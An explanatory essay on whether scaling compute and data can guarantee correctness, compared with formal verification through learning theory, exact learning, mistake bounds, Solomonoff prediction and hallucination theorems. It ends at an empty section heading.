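# Can more compute and data guarantee correctness? Scaling and formal verification compared

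## What counts as a guarantee of correctness

A computer system is correct when its behaviour agrees with its specification, a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. Programmers traditionally aim for correctness by writing out every rule the machine follows. In machine learning, a training procedure instead adjusts the numbers inside a model, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. A large model has many billions of parameters. Models tend to make fewer errors as developers scale them up, which means increasing the size of the model, the amount of training data or the computation, including the computation used for each answer. In formal verification, someone proves mathematically that an exact description of the system meets the specification, and a machine checks the proof.

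Scaling has produced systems that are right almost all the time on many tasks. The definition of "right" partly determines whether scaling could ever justify claiming that no error remains, or whether that claim always needs a proof.

### One program, three claims

Consider a program that takes two whole numbers and reports whether the first is at least as large as the second. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) uses this task to show how much two standards of success can differ. Suppose each number has 27 binary digits, so it lies between 0 and about 134 million, and a tester draws 10,000 pairs at random and finds one wrong answer.

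The tester can now report that the program is right on 99.99% of sampled inputs. Strictly, this describes only the sample, but people usually hear it as a claim of average-case correctness, which means a low probability of error on inputs from a stated distribution. Here, that distribution makes all pairs equally likely.

A program that errs on 5 pairs in 10,000 would do this well, with at most one error, in only about 4% of such samples. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate over the whole distribution is below 5 in 10,000. This is a statistical guarantee, a bound on the error rate that holds with a stated confidence if the sampling assumptions are true.

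Universal correctness means no error on any permitted input. This program has already given one wrong answer, so it is not universally correct, but 10,000 right answers would not have proved that it was. Suppose the programmer had mistakenly written a program that reports whether the first number is strictly larger. György and colleagues observe that this rule differs from the intended one only when the numbers are equal, which happens with probability 2⁻ᵐ for random numbers of m binary digits. At 27 digits, that is one pair in 134 million. The faulty program would pass 10,000 random tests more than 99.99% of the time, and a tester would have to draw about 400 million pairs for a 95% chance of including an equal one. Anyone who read the program, however, would think to test equal numbers, such as 7 and 7.

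In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers, and so had 2⁵⁴ possible inputs. At some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime, but its users needed all of them to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones would come up. Testing only a sample could miss whole classes of critical cases, so Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...".

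The remark is a little too strong, because testing every input of a function that has finitely many does prove it correct, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. A machine that makes a billion comparisons a second would get through the 2⁵⁴ pairs in about seven months. For 64-bit numbers, an ordinary size today, the same job would take about 10²² years, so Dijkstra's advice to stop treating the mechanism as a black box still applies. In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, he described the alternative of studying the internal structure and arguing from it that if certain cases work, all the others must work too.

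He also noted that a program is less likely to be correct the more components it has. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability roughly pᴺ. A program with 10,000 components, each 99.99% likely to be correct and failing independently, has a 37% chance of being correct.

### What training aims at and what scale adds

Training minimizes a loss, which measures how bad an output is. In the simplest version, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training lowers the average loss over the examples, and people who train models hope that future inputs will come from the same distribution and that the average loss on them will also be low. Learning theory studies how far a given number of examples justifies that hope. Exact learning, a term György and colleagues take from Dana Angluin's work in the 1980s, uses a stricter standard,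 the loss on the worst input. The strictly-larger program, for example, has an average error of 2⁻²⁷ but a worst-case error of 1.

Training with the usual loss can even make an exact model inexact. György and colleagues cite a finding by Guy Van den Broeck about a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) whose initial parameters solve a particular logic problem exactly. Training it on instances of that problem can destroy the exact solution.

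Scaling helps because a bigger model can represent more intricate rules, more computation lets it fit them more closely or work through an answer in steps, and more data includes rarer cases. For example, a training set of a million random pairs probably contains no equal pair, while a set of a billion contains about seven. At 64 digits, even a billion pairs would almost certainly contain none. When a benchmark exposes a weakness, developers deliberately add examples of that kind and retrain, but this works only for weaknesses somebody has found.

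Each of these averages applies to one distribution of inputs, and the inputs met in use may differ from those used for training or testing, which is called distribution shift. If the strictly-larger program is used to check ages against a minimum of 18, it rejects every eighteen-year-old, although its error rate on random pairs was one in 134 million. The shift can also be less obvious. György and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and co-workers on small logic puzzles, each a list of rules and facts with a yes-or-no query. A network that reached near-perfect accuracy on puzzles from one random generator did not maintain it on puzzles from a second, though both generators covered the whole space of puzzles with a similar share of yes answers. When György and colleagues trained a model to write out each deduction, it scored 1.0 on the generator it had trained on and 0.999 on the other,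 which is a large improvement but still not exact.

*Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) names three causes of such distribution shifts: natural change, people adapting rationally to the use of the model, and adversaries looking for its weaknesses. For complex systems, the starting distribution is also uncertain. Nobody can perfectly characterise the inputs that a self-driving car will meet, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate in operation, according to *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022). A mathematically valid statistical guarantee may therefore not hold for the conditions in which the car actually drives.

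### What a proof consists of

The comparison program is small enough to show all four parts of formal verification. The model of the system is an exact description of what the program does. Suppose the program takes two whole numbers, a and b. If b is 0, it returns yes. Otherwise, if a is 0, it returns no. Otherwise, it subtracts 1 from each number and starts again. The specification is that for all whole-number inputs a and b, the program returns yes exactly when a ≥ b.

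The proof is by induction on b. When b is 0, the program correctly returns yes, because every whole number is at least 0. Now assume that the program is right for some b and every first number, and consider b + 1. If the first number is 0, the program correctly returns no, because 0 is smaller than b + 1. If the first number is a + 1, the program compares a with b, which it does correctly by assumption, and a + 1 ≥ b + 1 exactly when a ≥ b. So the program is right for every pair of whole numbers, however many digits they have. Swapping the program's first two checks turns it into the strictly-larger program, and the proof then fails at b = 0, because the program returns no when it compares 0 with 0.

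The remaining part is the checker. People write proofs in proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, and a small component called the kernel accepts or rejects each finished proof. Rocq's *Library Coq.Arith.PeanoNat* contains this result, with the order of the numbers reversed, as a one-line lemma: "(n <=? m) = true <-> n <= m". The left side is the program's output, and the right side is the mathematical relation.

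The most important property of a checker is soundness, which means that it never accepts a false claim. A sound checker may still fail to accept a true one. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues) describes sound methods that analyze simplified approximations of a neural network and therefore raise false alarms about properties that hold. A failed proof attempt is thus not evidence of an error. Soundness also means that the origin of a proof does not matter. Donaldson (2026), who has worked on both verification and random testing at Imperial College London, stresses that a language model may produce any number of bad proofs, and they will only waste time as long as the checker works correctly.

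A proof's trusted base is everything the proof takes for granted: the specification, the checker, the compiler (which translates the program into machine instructions), the hardware and the assumptions about the environment. If someone had typed > instead of ≥ in the specification, a sound checker would have accepted a proof that the faulty program is correct. Donaldson therefore wants people to review and test specifications more carefully as machines write more of the proofs.

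A small proof-checking kernel reduces what people have to take on trust, but it cannot eliminate it. Lean defines the whole numbers by starting at zero and adding one repeatedly, and counting down one at a time is too slow for large numbers. Its developers therefore had the kernel hand such arithmetic to a fast library, usually GMP, and they acknowledge that a mismatch between the fast code and the definitions could undermine soundness. A list in the Lean Zulip chat archive (2025) gives fifteen functions handled this way, including comparison, and a contributor there suggests that anyone who distrusts GMP run a separate checker. In a passage quoted by the blogger egdaylight, Dijkstra had already conceded that proving a proof flawless would take another proof, which would itself need proving, and so on without end.

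In *Program and Code*, Hähnle uses "program" for the mathematical object with an exact meaning and "code" for the thing that produces signals on a device. The proof above is about a program. It applies to code only if the compiler and the hardware work correctly, and to the world only if the assumptions about the environment are true. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, gives an example of such an assumption failing. On October 5, 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. Smith argues that a correctness proof would not have prevented the alarm, because such a proof relates the program to the designers' picture of the world, which left out the moon's echo.

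### Being correct and being known to be correct

A trained network might compare every pair correctly, but its users might not be able to tell. György and colleagues note that, without a way to reason about the network's internals, confirming this could require running all 2²ᵐ inputs. They treat achieving exactness and knowing that it has been achieved as separate goals, and think the first is worth attempting even when success can't be confirmed. Dijkstra wanted programmers to produce both a correct program and a convincing demonstration that it is correct.

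People often confuse whether a system is correct with whether its correctness is guaranteed. A guarantee here means a justified claim that the system is correct. Proving an old program correct changes what people are entitled to claim about it, but not the program itself. A system can also happen to be perfect without having a guarantee. Evidence that scaling reduces errors, even to zero, would therefore not by itself settle whether scaling can guarantee correctness.

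Both questions also assume a standard of correctness, which not every task has. For arithmetic or proof checking, the rules determine the right answer for every well-formed input, including inputs nobody has seen. No one has a formula that separates camera images that show a pedestrian from those that do not, so a large collection of labelled photographs serves as the specification. "No error on any input" then has no precise meaning beyond those photographs. Engineers can still specify parts of the behaviour. Dolcetti and colleagues describe the usual form, a precondition on the input together with a postcondition on the output. For instance, if two images differ by less than some small amount, the label must stay the same. A proof of that property would be a real guarantee, but a detector that gives every image the same label would also satisfy it. Engineers can also specify the behaviour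 of the whole car, by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from anything in its way, but then the proof needs assumptions about what the camera reports.

### Where the disagreement lies

Some researchers expect scale to make errors rare enough. György and colleagues describe their hope that ever-larger models, corrected benchmark by benchmark, will become logically coherent for practical purposes and perhaps even exact. György and colleagues argue instead that learning must aim at exactness from the start, since even an unlikely mistake is unacceptable where it could be catastrophic. Dolcetti and colleagues want proofs to cover the whole system, including its data processing and the interactions between its components, whereas most verification research has looked only at the trained model. Donaldson prefers to have learned components make proposals and a checker that uses no machine learning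 decide whether to accept them.

Others doubt that either scaling or formal verification guarantees what matters in the physical world. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in a column that egdaylight quotes, writes that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". She traces virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements.

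## What a finite amount of data can guarantee

Random examples can be used to learn a program as well as to test a finished one. Learning theorists have shown that, with enough examples, the learned program will almost certainly make few errors on inputs like those in its training data. Ruling out every error usually takes far more examples, unless someone chooses the examples, checks the learner's guesses or supplies part of the answer in advance.

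### Probably approximately correct learning

In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), Valiant gave the definition of learning that most later theory builds on. He assumed that each kind of example occurs with a fixed frequency, and he required a learner to succeed whatever those frequencies are. He illustrated the idea with an urn of marbles. Suppose the marbles come in 20 types, and the goal is to draw a sample whose missing types together make up less than 1% of the urn. As long as the missing types make up at least 1%, each draw has at least a 1% chance of turning up a new type, and a new type can turn up only 20 times. By Valiant's formula, about 4,900 draws give a 99% chance of success. The guarantee allows the sample to miss rare types, and it will probably miss a type that accounts for one marble in a billion.

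The modern definition makes the same two allowances. A learner is probably approximately correct if, with probability at least 1−δ, it returns a rule with an error rate of at most ε. "Approximately" allows for the error rate ε, and "probably" allows for a chance of up to δ that an unrepresentative sample misleads the learner.

The usual example is a linear classifier, which multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and returns yes if the total is at least 0. The comparison program from the previous section can take this form, with d = 100 for two 50-digit binary numbers. The digits of the first number get the weights 2⁴⁹, 2⁴⁸ and so on down to 1, and the digits of the second get the same weights with a minus sign, so the weighted sum is the first number minus the second. With a constant of 0, the classifier returns yes if the first number is at least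 as large as the second, and with a constant of −1, it returns yes only if the first is larger.

Suppose a learner sees n random examples with correct answers and picks any linear classifier that fits them all. A classifier with an error rate above ε fits all n examples with probability at most (1−ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). There are fewer than 2^10,000 different linear classifiers on 100 binary digits, so the chance that any with an error rate above ε fits all the examples is less than 2^10,000 × e^(−εn). For ε = 1%, about 694,000 examples bring this chance below 1%, even though there are 2¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10³⁰) possible inputs. Fewer than a thousand more examples bring it below one in a million.

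A finer argument replaces the number of classifiers with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers this is about d. György and colleagues quote the resulting bound: with probability at least 1−δ, the expected error is of order

d log(n/δ) / n.

Here d is the number of inputs to the classifier, n is the number of examples and δ is the permitted chance of failure. "Of order" means the formula leaves out a constant factor. For d = 100 and δ = 1%, the formula gives about 0.2% for a million examples and 2.5 in a million for a billion examples. This is a mathematical reason to expect more data to help, whatever the distribution of inputs.

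The bound holds only if the test inputs come independently from the same distribution as the training inputs and some linear classifier gives the right answer everywhere. The learner must also be able to find a rule that fits, which can be infeasible for richer families of rules. Valiant's example is an encryption scheme with a secret key. If nobody can work out how to imitate the scheme, even after seeing many messages of their choice encrypted, then no practical learner can learn it from examples, although anyone with the key can compute it easily. György and colleagues also concede that readers may reasonably doubt that such bounds are relevant to neural networks. If d were a parameter count in the billions, the formula would give no useful number until the examples greatly outnumbered the parameters. They still expect errors to fall steadily with more data, because scaling experiments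 have found this.

For a finite set of inputs, a low enough average error does imply that there are no errors. If all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs are equally likely, an error rate below 2⁻¹⁰⁰ must be zero. But the bound doesn't get that low until n, the number of examples, is larger than 2¹⁰⁰, the number of inputs.

### Why the family of rules must be limited

The bound also depends on the learner ruling out most conceivable rules in advance. For example, there are 8 possible inputs of three binary digits and 256 possible yes-or-no rules for classifying them. After the learner has seen the right answers for 6 of the inputs, 4 rules still fit. For each of the two remaining inputs, two of these rules return yes and two return no. Without other information, the learner can't infer anything about the remaining inputs from the examples it has seen.

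By the no-free-lunch theorem, every learner does no better than chance on unseen inputs when averaged over all possible rules, however many inputs there are. So for any learner, there is some rule that it learns badly unless it sees a large share of all the inputs. On 100 binary digits there are 2^(2^100) possible rules, and fewer than 2^10,000 of them are linear. Assuming that the right rule is linear therefore excludes nearly all the alternatives before any data arrives. A probably approximately correct guarantee is only as good as an assumption of this kind. The right rule for comparing numbers is linear, but nobody can prove that the right rule for recognizing pedestrians belongs to the family that a given network can learn.

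### What random examples cannot settle

In exact learning, a rule is judged by its worst input, so a low average error is not enough. György and colleagues point out that this is the same as requiring good performance on every possible distribution at once, because if a rule fails on any input, some distribution puts all its weight on that input.

Their first result shows how much harder this is, even for linear rules. Suppose the right rule either returns yes only when all d digits are 0, or never returns yes. With uniformly random inputs, the learner almost certainly sees only "no" until it has drawn a number of examples comparable to 2ᵈ. Until then it can only guess between the two rules. Valiant had noticed the same difficulty, writing that if a rule is true of only one input, a learner can find that input only by an exponential search or with a more powerful source of information. His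 setup avoids the problem by giving the learner typical inputs on which the rule is true.

The learner in this example sees only one kind of answer, but a learner can also fail when both answers are common. The rules "at least as large" and "larger" each return yes on about half of all random pairs. They differ only when the two numbers are equal, which for random 50-digit binary numbers has probability 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. György and colleagues prove that any learner given fewer than 2⁴⁹ random examples, about 563 trillion, will fail to identify at least one of the two rules with probability at least 1/4.

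The proof is short and doesn't depend on how the learner works:

1. If the sample contains no equal pair, the two rules give exactly the same labels, so the learner receives the same data whichever rule is right.
2. Given the same data, the learner returns the same answer, which can match at most one of the rules. (If the learner makes random choices, apply this to each possible run.)
3. The chance of failing on the first rule plus the chance of failing on the second is therefore at least the chance that the sample contains no equal pair.
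4. With n examples, that chance is (1−2⁻⁵⁰)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − n × 2⁻⁵⁰. For n below 2⁴⁹, this is more than 1/2.
5. So at least one of the two chances of failure is more than 1/4.

Their general theorem replaces 2⁻⁵⁰ with p, the smallest probability, over all pairs of rules in a family, that the two rules disagree on a random input. With fewer than 1/(2p) examples, every learner fails on some rule in the family with probability at least 1/4. This bound is close to the true requirement, because multiplying it by about the logarithm of the number of rules gives enough examples.

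The theorem does not depend on the learner's size or how much computation it uses, so a larger network, or one that trains for longer on the same pairs, faces the same limit. More data helps, but each extra digit in the two numbers doubles the amount required. A machine that drew a billion pairs a second would reach 2⁴⁹ pairs in six and a half days, but would need about 20 trillion years for 100-digit binary numbers.

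A learner that picks the wrong rule still has a negligible average error. It is wrong on about one random pair in 10¹⁵, far better than the general bound guarantees. At a billion random comparisons per second, the first mistake would take about 13 days on average to appear.

### How far the result reaches

The theorem assumes random samples, and its conclusion can fail if even one example is chosen deliberately. For instance, adding the pair 7 and 7 with the answer yes rules out "larger". Ties are also common when people compare ages, prices and football scores, so a learner trained on real comparisons would probably find out early whether a tie gets the answer yes.

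Making half the pairs equal solves the problem for these two rules, but no distribution solves it for all linear classifiers. For every input, there is a linear classifier that returns yes on that input alone. That input is the only one on which it differs from the classifier that always returns no. Under any distribution, at least one of the 2¹⁰⁰ inputs has a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so by the theorem, a learner that must handle any linear rule can need 2⁹⁹ random examples.

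However, a developer only needs a learner to find the one right rule, not to be able to learn every possible rule. A program that always returns the rule "at least as large", whatever its training data, learns that rule exactly without any examples. György and colleagues accept this point and respond with a theorem about learners that have no built-in preference for one rule.

A learner is symmetric if changing the training data in some systematic way changes the learned rule in the same way. For example, if someone swaps yes and no throughout the training data, many networks will learn the same rule with yes and no swapped. If someone reorders the digits the same way in every input, a plain multilayer network will learn the same rule on the reordered digits. Both results hold on average over the network's random starting parameters. Transformers do take account of order, but they treat all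 symbols alike at the start of training, so swapping 0 and 1 throughout doesn't affect how well they learn.

These symmetries turn "at least as large" into "larger". Exchanging the two numbers turns "the first is at least as large as the second" into "the second is at least as large as the first", and swapping yes and no then turns that into "the first is larger". Swapping 0 and 1 in every digit has the same effect as exchanging the numbers, because it reverses their order of size. If the pairs are uniformly random, a learner with these symmetries is therefore exactly as likely to succeed on one rule as on the other. The earlier proof showed that it must fail on one of them with probability at least 1/4, so it must fail that often on both. The result therefore applies to a particular learner on a particular task.

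The theorem covers a network trained from scratch. A language model that has already read millions of sentences containing "at least" and "more than" is no longer symmetric between the two, and may need only a few examples, or none. But its preference comes from its earlier training data, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that this preference is correct. György and colleagues conclude more generally that the more symmetries a learner has, the more alternatives its data must exclude. They think this is a difficulty for systems that handle natural language, because such systems must be very flexible.

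### Choosing the examples

A teacher who knows the right rule can choose examples that are much more efficient than random ones. György and colleagues prove that for any linear classifier on d binary digits, a maximum-margin learner can recover the classifier exactly from some set of at most 2d + 2 examples. For two 50-digit binary numbers, that is at most 202 examples, compared with the hundreds of trillions of random ones.

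A maximum-margin learner places the boundary between yes and no as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. Only those nearest examples affect where the boundary goes. In the comparison task, they are the equal pairs, where the answer is barely yes, and the pairs in which the first number is smaller by exactly one, where it is barely no. There are about 2⁵⁰ of each, but the teacher doesn't need them all. The learner's weights are a combination of differences between a nearest yes-example and a nearest no-example. By Carathéodory's theorem in geometry, d + 1 of these differences are always enough. Each difference uses two examples, so 2d + 2 examples are enough.

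The teacher's choice among the nearest examples matters. In one experiment, György and colleagues gave a maximum-margin learner random examples from only this nearest group. The number of examples it needed to be exact still grew exponentially with the number of digits.

The result also depends on the learner. Gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, converges to the maximum-margin boundary when it trains a linear classifier with the usual loss, but it can be very slow. In another experiment, György and colleagues used a good teaching set that grew only in proportion to the number of digits, and training time still appeared to grow steeply. They expect a multilayer network trained on the same few examples to do very poorly, because so many other rules would fit those examples. More powerful learners need larger teaching sets, and finding the smallest one may be infeasible.

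A more basic limitation is that the teacher must already know the right rule and know that the learner is of the right kind. Both conditions can be met for comparing numbers, but a programmer who knew the rule could simply write it down. György and colleagues have in mind systems that must learn language from ordinary data and also learn to reason by known rules, so a teacher can control part of their training data.

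### Asking for counterexamples

A learner can also query an oracle, a source that always answers correctly, as in Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988). In a membership query, the learner submits one input and receives the right answer for it. In an equivalence query, it submits a proposed rule, and the oracle either confirms that the rule is right on every input or returns a counterexample, an input on which it is wrong. To succeed, the learner must stop and output a rule that is exactly right.

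If a learner in the comparison task proposes "larger", the oracle has to answer with an equal pair, because equal pairs are the only counterexamples. One query therefore gives the learner a counterexample that would take 10¹⁵ random examples to find.

Angluin describes a strategy that works for any finite family of rules. For each input, the learner takes the answer that most of the remaining candidates give, and it submits the rule made up of these majority answers. If the oracle returns a counterexample, the majority was wrong on that input, so the learner can discard at least half of the candidates. The learner therefore needs at most log₂ N queries for a family of N rules. For linear classifiers on 100 binary digits, that is fewer than 10,000. Angluin notes that keeping a list of all the remaining candidates is usually impractical, but she describes efficient methods for some families,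 such as the rules that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can apply to strings of any length.

Counterexamples don't always help this much. Suppose the right rule returns yes on only one secret string of n binary digits, like a password, and the learner may propose only rules of this type. The counterexample to a wrong proposal can be the proposed string itself, which eliminates only one candidate. Angluin shows that the learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries, even if it can also use membership queries. If the learner may also propose the rule that never returns yes, the only possible counterexample to that rule is the secret string, so a single query reveals it.

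In every case, the guarantee comes from the oracle. To answer yes to an equivalence query, the oracle must be able to establish that a proposed rule is right on all inputs, which is the problem formal verification addresses. For the comparison program, the induction proof in the previous section would be enough. Exact learning with such an oracle is possible only on the assumption that the checking problem has already been solved.

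Angluin doubted that a human expert could reliably answer equivalence queries, and considered using random tests instead. The learner checks each rule it proposes against a batch of random examples. It takes any disagreement as a counterexample, and accepts the rule if there is none. The batches grow slightly with each proposal to keep the total chance of a mistake below δ. With ε and δ both at 1%, the first batch has about 530 examples and the tenth about 1,150. The tests need few examples, but they weaken the guarantee from exact to probably approximately correct. In the comparison task, the rule "larger" would almost certainly pass.

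### Building in the structure

Valiant suspected that only fairly simple rules could be learned directly from examples. If so, he wrote, a teacher would have to build complicated ideas out of simple ones, naming them and putting them in order much as a programmer does.

*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves that 40 training examples are enough for a neural network to learn, with high probability, to add any two 10-digit binary numbers exactly, even though there are about a million such pairs. Each example teaches one small step at one position, such as what to do when both digits are 1. The network carries out the steps that apply, a separate procedure rounds its output to 0s and 1s, and the result becomes the next input. Addition finishes after at most 20 rounds.

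The result depends heavily on the designers, who break the algorithm into local steps and encode the examples so that the steps can't interfere with each other. The proof also concerns networks with an infinitely wide hidden layer, and it relies on averaging the outputs of many such networks to cancel out the effects of their random starting parameters. Longer numbers require proportionally more examples.

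In *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion build less into their learner and reach much longer inputs. The learner is a small network that controls a reading and writing head on an unlimited grid, so it can do sums as a child does on squared paper. It trains on records of an expert procedure that show what the head read, what it wrote and where it moved, but not the internal state behind each action. After training on 25 records of binary additions with at most 3 digits per number, some networks passed tests on 5,000-digit numbers. The longest of those sums takes about 50 million steps, all of which have to be right.

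The data did not guarantee this result. Papazov and colleagues constructed faulty controllers that match the expert on every sum of up to 3 digits but stop too early on some longer ones, so even a complete set of short examples could not have excluded them. The correct controller for addition needs 11 internal states. The faulty one needs only 14, and some of the trained networks were large enough to represent it. Most of the larger networks still passed the long tests. Papazov and colleagues attribute this to a helpful bias in the training method, but say its source and reliability are still open questions.

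Longer tests could not have proved the networks correct either. Papazov and colleagues show that no algorithm can compute, for every pair of controllers of this kind, a length such that agreement on all inputs up to that length guarantees agreement on all inputs. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program.

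Papazov and colleagues therefore extracted an explicit table of states and actions from each of several trained networks, and proved by induction that the table performs addition or multiplication correctly for numbers of any length. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote the proofs. The researchers checked the arguments, and a program checked the finite list of transitions. Extending the result from the tables to the networks requires further assumptions, for example that the network's internal state never drifts too far from the corresponding state in the table, however long the calculation. The researchers support these assumptions with experiments but haven't proved them.

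## What unlimited data and compute could guarantee

A learner that has to stop after a fixed number of random examples can miss a rare case. The strongest theoretical result in favour of scaling concerns learners that never have to stop and have unlimited memory and computing time. They receive inputs one after another, predict each answer and then see the right one. Under these conditions, some learners make only a finite number of mistakes, however long they run.

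### A limited number of mistakes

The halving algorithm applies Angluin's majority strategy to a stream of inputs, without an oracle to supply counterexamples. It predicts the answer that most of the remaining candidate rules give, then removes the rules that were wrong, so each mistake removes at least half of them. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, one of which is right, it makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the stream is. *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* (2019) gives this proof, and *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2025) credits the algorithm to Barzdin (1972) and Littlestone (1988).

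This bound makes no assumption about where the inputs come from, so it holds even if their distribution shifts over time or an opponent chooses them after studying the learner. Doubling the number of candidate rules raises the bound by only one mistake. Counting the votes of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules one by one is infeasible, but some simple families of rules allow shortcuts. For example, Littlestone's Winnow algorithm nearly matches the halving bound when the right rule is "yes if any of these few features is present".

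The list of rules can be infinite. A learner can go down it in order, always using the first rule that fits all the data so far. If the right rule is kth on the list, the learner makes at most k − 1 mistakes, and it doesn't need to be given k. Zhou Lu proves in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (2023) that a learner can keep its mistakes finite exactly when the candidate rules form a list of families, each with its own fixed limit on mistakes. The rules "yes if x is at least t", where t can be any real number, do not meet this condition. An opponent can always pick an x between the largest number known to get a no and the smallest known to get a yes, then declare the learner's prediction wrong.

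Ray Solomonoff's predictor, from 1964, uses every computer program to predict the next digit of a binary sequence. A program that is n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1024. The predictor drops programs that disagree with the sequence so far, then predicts the digit with more of the remaining weight behind it. If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the predictor never drops it, so the remaining weight never falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The total weight starts at no more than 1, and each mistake removes at least half of what remains, so the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes.

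*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that bounds of this kind hold for any computable source. This is a very weak assumption, which all physical theories meet, according to *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*. If the source is random, like a biased coin, even someone who knew the bias would keep making mistakes, so the guarantee concerns the probabilities. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff showed that the total squared gap between his predictor's probabilities and the true ones has a finite limit, set by the length of the shortest description of the source. Hutter shows in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* that the predictor's average number of errors also converges to that of the best predictor that knows the source.

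Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, because finding the surviving programs requires determining which of them will ever print another digit, and this is the halting problem again. A real machine can only approximate the predictor, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that a very close approximation can still do badly. The proof takes an opening stretch of digits to which the ideal predictor assigns a very low probability, say 2⁻⁵⁰, and spoils only the predictions for sequences that begin that way. When errors are averaged using the ideal predictor's probabilities, a billion spoiled predictions add less than a millionth of an error. But on a sequence that does begin that way, the approximation gets all billion predictions wrong. Random sampling had the same weakness in the comparison task.

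### When the last mistake happens

In 1967, E. Mark Gold defined successful learning as requiring only eventual correctness. His learner receives information about an unknown language indefinitely and makes a new guess at each step. According to the abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, the learner succeeds if, after some finite time, its guesses are all the same and all correct. It doesn't have to know when it has reached that point, and it could still succeed after a billion wrong guesses.

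The encyclopedia article *Language identification in the limit* gives a simple example. The learner sees strings from a language and always guesses that the language consists of exactly the strings seen so far. If the language is finite and every string eventually turns up, the guess will be right from some point on. But the learner can't tell that it has reached this point, because a new string might still appear.

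Likewise, the mistake bounds limit how many mistakes a learner makes but not when it makes them. A short program can print 10¹⁰⁰ zeros followed by ones for ever. If the program is a few hundred bits long, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most a few hundred mistakes on its output. But one of them will almost certainly come after the zeros end, when the predictor has already been right for longer than any machine could run.

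In the comparison task, a halving learner might quickly narrow its list to "at least as large" and "larger". These rules differ only when the two numbers are equal, which is rare in random pairs of long numbers, so it may take a very long time to find out whether the learner will make another mistake. The learner could rule out further mistakes earlier only by proving that all the rules still on its list agree on every possible input, or that only one is left. That proof would depend on the right rule having been on the list to begin with.

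A lifetime limit of 1,000 mistakes would be excellent for a spam filter. It offers little reassurance when one mistake could be fatal, because the system could still make another after a long run without errors.

### Tasks designed to make models fail

A hallucination usually means a plausible but false statement by a language model. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use the word for any wrong output and prove that every language model hallucinates on some task. They treat a model as a program that always finishes, and a task as a function with one correct output for each input. Their proof uses Georg Cantor's diagonal argument:

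1. Make a numbered list of models that a computer could generate. Include each model before training, after one example, after two, and so on.
2. Make a numbered list of all possible inputs.
3. Define the correct answer to input 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to input 1 as something other than model 1's answer, and so on.
4. Every model is now wrong on the input that has its own number.

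Here is the start of such a table for yes-or-no answers, with the answers that determine the truth in bold.

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 1 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 2 | no | no | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

Training a model on its mistakes doesn't help, because the retrained model is further down the list. The correct answers depend on models that were trained on correct answers, but the list can be arranged to avoid circularity. Model k is trained on at most k examples, and if these arrive in the order of the inputs, their answers are all fixed before the answer to input k is needed.

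To guarantee infinitely many errors, Xu and colleagues make the correct answer to input k differ from the answer of every model from 0 to k. Model 3 is then wrong on input 3 and on every later input. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, generalize the argument to any set of at least two possible answers. Their proof of infinitely many errors contains a slip. At input k, it contradicts model k mod (k+1), which is always model k, so it guarantees only one error per model. Contradicting the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on repairs the proof.

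Mohsin and colleagues conclude that language models free of hallucination are mathematically impossible, but their argument proves much less. The correct answers in the table are defined only by differing from the models' answers, so nothing follows about a task that was set before anyone looked at those answers. The comparison program proved correct in the first section could also go on the list. Some function would differ from it, but the program would still be right about every pair of numbers. Since the argument applies to verified programs as much as to trained ones, it gives no reason to prefer verification to scaling.

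Other limits come from the task itself, so they apply to handwritten programs as well as models. Mohsin and colleagues give a sound proof that every model makes infinitely many errors on the halting problem if it must answer yes or no. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could correct them with a finite table, and the result would solve the halting problem. Some tasks take too long, such as Xu and colleagues' example of listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, which for n = 50 means about 10¹⁵ strings. Adding layers to a model makes each step larger but doesn't remove the exponential growth.

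Xu and colleagues say that language models without outside aids can't be used automatically for any safety-critical decision. Their theorem doesn't support this claim for a specific task that a model can compute. They accept that the theorem doesn't cover models with other sources of information about the right answers, such as databases or programmed rules.

### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

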